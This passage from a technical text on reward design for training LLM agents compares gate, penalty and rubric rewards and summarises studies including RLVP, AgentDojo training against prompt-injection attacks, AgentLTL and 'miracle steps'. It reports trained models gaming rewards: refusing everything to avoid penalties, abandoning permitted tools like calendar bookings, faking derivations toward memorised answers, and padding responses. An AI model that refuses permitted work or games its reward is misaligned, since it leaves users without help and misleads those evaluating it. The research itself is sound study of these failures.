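Let $u$ be 1 if an attempt reaches the right result and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v$ be the number of rules it breaks. A *gate* counts a success only if the attempt broke no rule:

$$r_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } v = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } v > 0 \end{cases}$$

The six checks that Cao and colleagues used to evaluate customer-service agents work this way. A *penalty* subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each violation:

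$$r_{\text{penalty}} = u - \lambda v$$

A *rubric* lists criteria, gives each a weight $w_i$, and adds up the weights of those the attempt meets ($c_i = 1$ if it meets criterion $i$, otherwise 0):

$$r_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the shop has two rules for the refund task: look up the delivery date before paying, and never pay the same order twice. Attempt B breaks the first rule and D breaks the second. The mistaken fee in C is an arithmetic error that breaks neither rule. The rubric gives four points for the right final database, three for the lookup, two for paying no more than once, and one for telling the customer the right amount. Each cell shows the reward, with GRPO's advantage in brackets.

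| Label | A: pass, no violation | B: pass, one violation | C: fail, no violation | D: fail, one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Gate | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1 (+1.34) | 0.5 (+0.45) | 0 (−0.45) | −0.5 (−1.34) |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 2$ | 1 (+1.34) | −1 (−0.45) | 0 (+0.45) | −2 (−1.34) |
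| Rubric | 1 (+1.53) | 0.7 (+0.22) | 0.5 (−0.65) | 0.4 (−1.09) |

All of the new labels separate A from B, which the outcome label couldn't do, but they rank B and C differently. A success with $v$ violations scores higher than a failure with none when $1 - \lambda v > 0$, or $\lambda < 1/v$. This threshold is 1 for one violation and 0.25 for four. Under the rubric, B stays ahead of C unless the lookup is worth more than the five points given for the database and the message together.

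A smaller penalty can still make training discourage the shortcut. In the earlier example with a slow lookup, skipping the check raised the pass rate from 50% to 70%, so any $\lambda$ above 0.2 gives checking the higher average score. The higher threshold matters if you use the score to pick the best of several attempts or to build preference pairs, because both compare individual attempts.

### The price of not locating the violation

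Under the gate, every token of attempt B gets −0.58, including those in the five good steps. This does less harm than it might seem, because attempts that skip the check now never score, so the comparison between attempts that run the check and attempts that skip it is 55% against 0%. Detecting the difference takes fewer than ten attempts of each kind, compared with about 1,560 under the outcome label.

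That advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. Suppose there are ten rules and the model follows each of them 80% of the time, independently. Only 11% of attempts break none. If 55% of those succeed, 6% of all attempts earn a reward, and 61% of groups of eight attempts contain no reward. When Cao and colleagues added their checks, the share of tasks their three models solved in all four trials fell from 18–58%, depending on the domain, to 2–24%. A penalty or a rubric still distinguishes an attempt with one violation from an attempt with five.

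*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) measured more directly the effect of not marking which action earned a reward or penalty. Its method puts each penalty on the tokens of the action that broke a rule and gives a small credit to the tokens of an action that complies. On a series of linked file-editing tasks, combining the same rule rewards into one score for the trajectory doubled the number of attempts needed to reach a set success rate.

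No version of the score can reward a check that the model never makes, because every attempt gets the same penalty and GRPO learns from differences between attempts. In one of Li and Shi's tasks, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone failed. With a single demonstration added, the model succeeded on every new instance.

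### When doing nothing scores best

An agent that refuses every request breaks few rules and earns 0 under a penalty of $\lambda$ per violation. An agent that acts earns $p - \lambda w$ on average, where $p$ is its success rate and $w$ its average number of violations, so refusing is better if $\lambda$ exceeds $p/w$. For example, an untrained model that succeeds 10% of the time and averages 0.6 violations does better by refusing when $\lambda$ is above about 0.17. A penalty large enough to correct a competent model can therefore teach a weak model to refuse everything.

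Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained a model to prove theorems with a penalty for errors and no reward for success, it stopped proving anything in all three runs. They recommend keeping the outcome reward, penalising specific actions rather than a lack of progress, rewarding the compliant alternative, and showing the model a few compliant examples first. Agents trained this way kept a high success rate on simulated administration and customer-service tasks and broke almost no rules. On a benchmark of real terminal tasks, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The success rate there was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% for training on outcomes alone. That gap was within the noise, but there were too few successes to tell how the penalty affects a capable agent.

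The choice of rules matters too. On airline customer-service tasks, Li and Shi tried generic rules, such as confirming before a call, and the agent soon stopped making risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this collapse, but training with them didn't beat outcome-only training on average. The policy rules could rule out forbidden changes to a booking but couldn't identify which permitted change the customer wanted.

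Using a gate as a reward doesn't create this trap by itself, because acting never scores below refusing. The risk returns when a developer trains the model to avoid whatever the gate rejects.

### Policy-Verified Self-Training

Yu tested a policy check both for choosing which successes to imitate and for choosing which attempts to avoid. Yu trained Qwen3-8B on tasks from the banking, travel and office parts of AgentDojo, holding out 23 user tasks for testing. Yu collected 2,351 attempts at the other tasks and counted violations with the rule-checking program described earlier.

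The reward has the penalty form, $u - \lambda v$, but Yu used it only to sort the attempts, so the value of $\lambda$ didn't matter. Training had two stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on 158 successful attempts without a violation.
2. Continue with DPO on 113 pairs. The preferred attempt is a success without a violation, and the rejected one contains a violation and ends just after the first forbidden call.

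The table gives results on the held-out tasks under attack, with no program blocking forbidden calls. The DPO versions differ only in their rejected attempts.

| Training | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on all successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning on successes without violations | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
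| Then DPO against failures without violations | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Then DPO against successful attacks | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Then DPO against any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Then DPO against attempts with violations | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Filtering the successes barely helped (28.8% against 30.8%) because most of them were already free of violations. Most violations were in failed attempts, which fine-tuning on successes discards with or without the filter.

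The controls make it unlikely that DPO alone caused the large fall. When none of the rejected attempts contained a violation, the rate stayed at 31.9%. When 54–55% of them did, it fell to 20–22%, and when all of them did, it fell to 10.3%. The violation-free control had only 73 pairs, but cutting the main version to 73 pairs still gave a rate of 6.2% in one run, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the difference.

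Ending the rejected attempt at the forbidden call roughly marks the location of the fault for DPO, since the penalised text stops there. Cutting the same attempts at a random turn instead raised the violation rate from 9.2% to 16.9% in a single run. On the test cases that every version completed without a technical error, the difference was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 17.3. Ending at the forbidden call probably helped, but choosing the right attempts to reject had a larger and clearer effect.

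The improvement carried over to a style of attack absent from training (37.7% to 11.0%). It also partly carried over to the office tasks when Yu trained only on banking and travel (34.8% to 16.7%). When the program was again set to block forbidden calls, it intervened in 8.8% of attempts instead of 39.2%.

### What the trained agent stopped doing

The overall completion rate doesn't show the loss on travel tasks. In the run that Yu broke down by domain, completion of travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, it fell from 64.3% to zero. Both held-out tasks of this kind required creating a calendar event, which the trained agent no longer did.

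According to Yu, the model must see an action in both permitted and forbidden contexts to learn when it is allowed. The model saw no approved bank transfers in training, because the only successful ones were payments that the program had wrongly rejected, and its permitted transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 test attempts. But the agent abandoned the calendar tool even though the collected attempts included 25 legitimate uses of it. Limiting the number of rejected examples per tool raised overall completion to 43.9% without helping on travel.

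In a separate test, Yu put the agent in 41 situations where the same tool could have a permitted or a forbidden target. The original model made the forbidden call in 56.1% of them and the trained model in none, while permitted calls rose from 19.5% to 24.4%. All the permitted calls were payments or emails, so the agent had learned to distinguish permitted from forbidden targets for those, but had learned simply to avoid hotel bookings and calendar events. Some of these situations also appeared in its training data.

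On the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the agent changed no bookings in 60 conversations after DPO with violating attempts as negatives. It still passed 31.7% of them, because some tasks require no change. A developer who tracked only the violation rate would have seen a perfect score, so permitted actions are worth counting too.

Yu tested only small models from one family, and several of the comparisons use a single run. The same program chose the training data and measured the violations, and Yu wrote some of its rules with these attacks in mind. AgentDojo measures successful attacks separately, so the drop in those is more independent evidence, but training against successful attacks reduced them just as much.

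The program's rules also had gaps. The program recognised a request for a change only from a list of twelve words and phrases, such as "set" and "schedule". One test request asked the agent to "add" an event, and the program would have refused the event. A rule missing from the program has the opposite effect, since attempts that break it still count as clean.

### Rubrics for tool use

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) express rules about the order, number and arguments of tool calls in a formal logic, and a program computes the weighted share of the rules that a trajectory satisfies. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a reward of 50% rule score, 25% correct answer and 25% similarity to a reference trajectory. On their benchmark of artificial arithmetic tools, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and the average rule score from 0.56 to 0.78. They did not train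 a model with the answer reward alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

Elkoussy and Perez also found that refusing to answer can satisfy a rule without doing what the rule was meant to encourage. The rule required every name and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output, and a refusal contains neither. When they told models to answer only from evidence or refuse, most of the extra answers that passed the rule for the two larger models were refusals. A training rubric would need a separate criterion for giving an answer.

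### Miracle steps

Mathematical reasoning is harder to check with fixed rules, so *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a separate rubric for each problem. The paper first looked at a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers, and sorted its correct answers with flawed reasoning into six types. These included generalising from a few cases, dividing by a quantity that might be zero, making mistakes that happened not to affect the answer, and *miracle steps*, where the solution jumps to the right result with no valid derivation. One model solved a wrong equation, got −827, and wrote the correct value, 73, on the next line.

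Such a model may already have memorised the answer. Mang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This is consistent with memorisation, though they acknowledge that it isn't proof.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem and score a set of solutions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce those scores. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, using either the rubric score divided by ten or a reward of 1 for a right answer.

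On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted was 26.7% after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training. The chance of at least one right answer, regardless of reasoning, was about 58% and 84%, so the rubric-trained model also solved more problems. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and left more room for slips.

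The fall in miracle steps is less certain than it appears because the count left out flawed solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score. Training on the rubric does not penalize those flaws, so leaving them out could make the rubric-trained model look better than it is.

Human reviewers also checked a sample of correct answers from both models. They found flaws in 152 of 403 from the outcome-trained model (38%) and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%), a difference that could be due to chance. The rubric-trained model solved more problems, so its sample may include harder ones. Still, the improvement is much smaller than in the headline figures.

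In the same review, Gemini, the judge, missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but it rejected 93 of the 555 they accepted. The rate of wrong rejections was similar for the two models, so these errors don't favour either in the comparison. The smaller reward model was less reliable. Of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were flawed, and training would give them full reward.

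Li and Shi tried a simpler judge, in which the model flagged its own violations. The model caught every violation and only 6% of its flags were wrong, but no run trained with this reward completed any tasks. Runs that used a fixed rule instead had an average success rate of 33%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. One successful run and two failures would give those numbers, so the comparison is weak evidence that small errors in a judge ruin training.

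### Filtering by process and outcome

A process score can also decide which attempts enter training without becoming part of the reward. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, developed a method of this kind called PROF. It samples more attempts than it needs and uses a process reward model to give each one the score

$$s = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h - \kappa \cdot [\text{one step, or too many steps}]$$

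where $r_h$ is the score of step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and the bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. PROF then ranks right and wrong answers separately. If ten of 16 attempts are right and it needs eight, it keeps the four right answers with the highest scores and four wrong ones. One version picks the wrong answers at random and another keeps those with the lowest scores. GRPO then trains on the selected attempts with the usual reward for the final answer.

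The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. "Blended" adds the average step score to the outcome reward.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blended | PROF, wrong answers at random | PROF, wrong answers by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

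Blending did worse than the outcome reward alone for all three models. With the blended reward, responses grew long and repetitive, which raised the average step score. Under PROF, an attempt with a wrong answer can't earn a positive reward, however good its steps look. PROF needs more computation per update because it discards some of the attempts it generates. Ye and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model still gained almost 2 points over GRPO with equal computation.

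PROF reduced flawed reasoning modestly. Before training, Claude found flaws in 26.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's right answers. Discarding the half with the lowest process scores removed 65.9% of the flawed answers, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. About 18% of the remaining answers would therefore still be flawed, and these flawed answers get the same positive advantage as sound ones. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of right answers on the test problems with PROF and 8% with GRPO.
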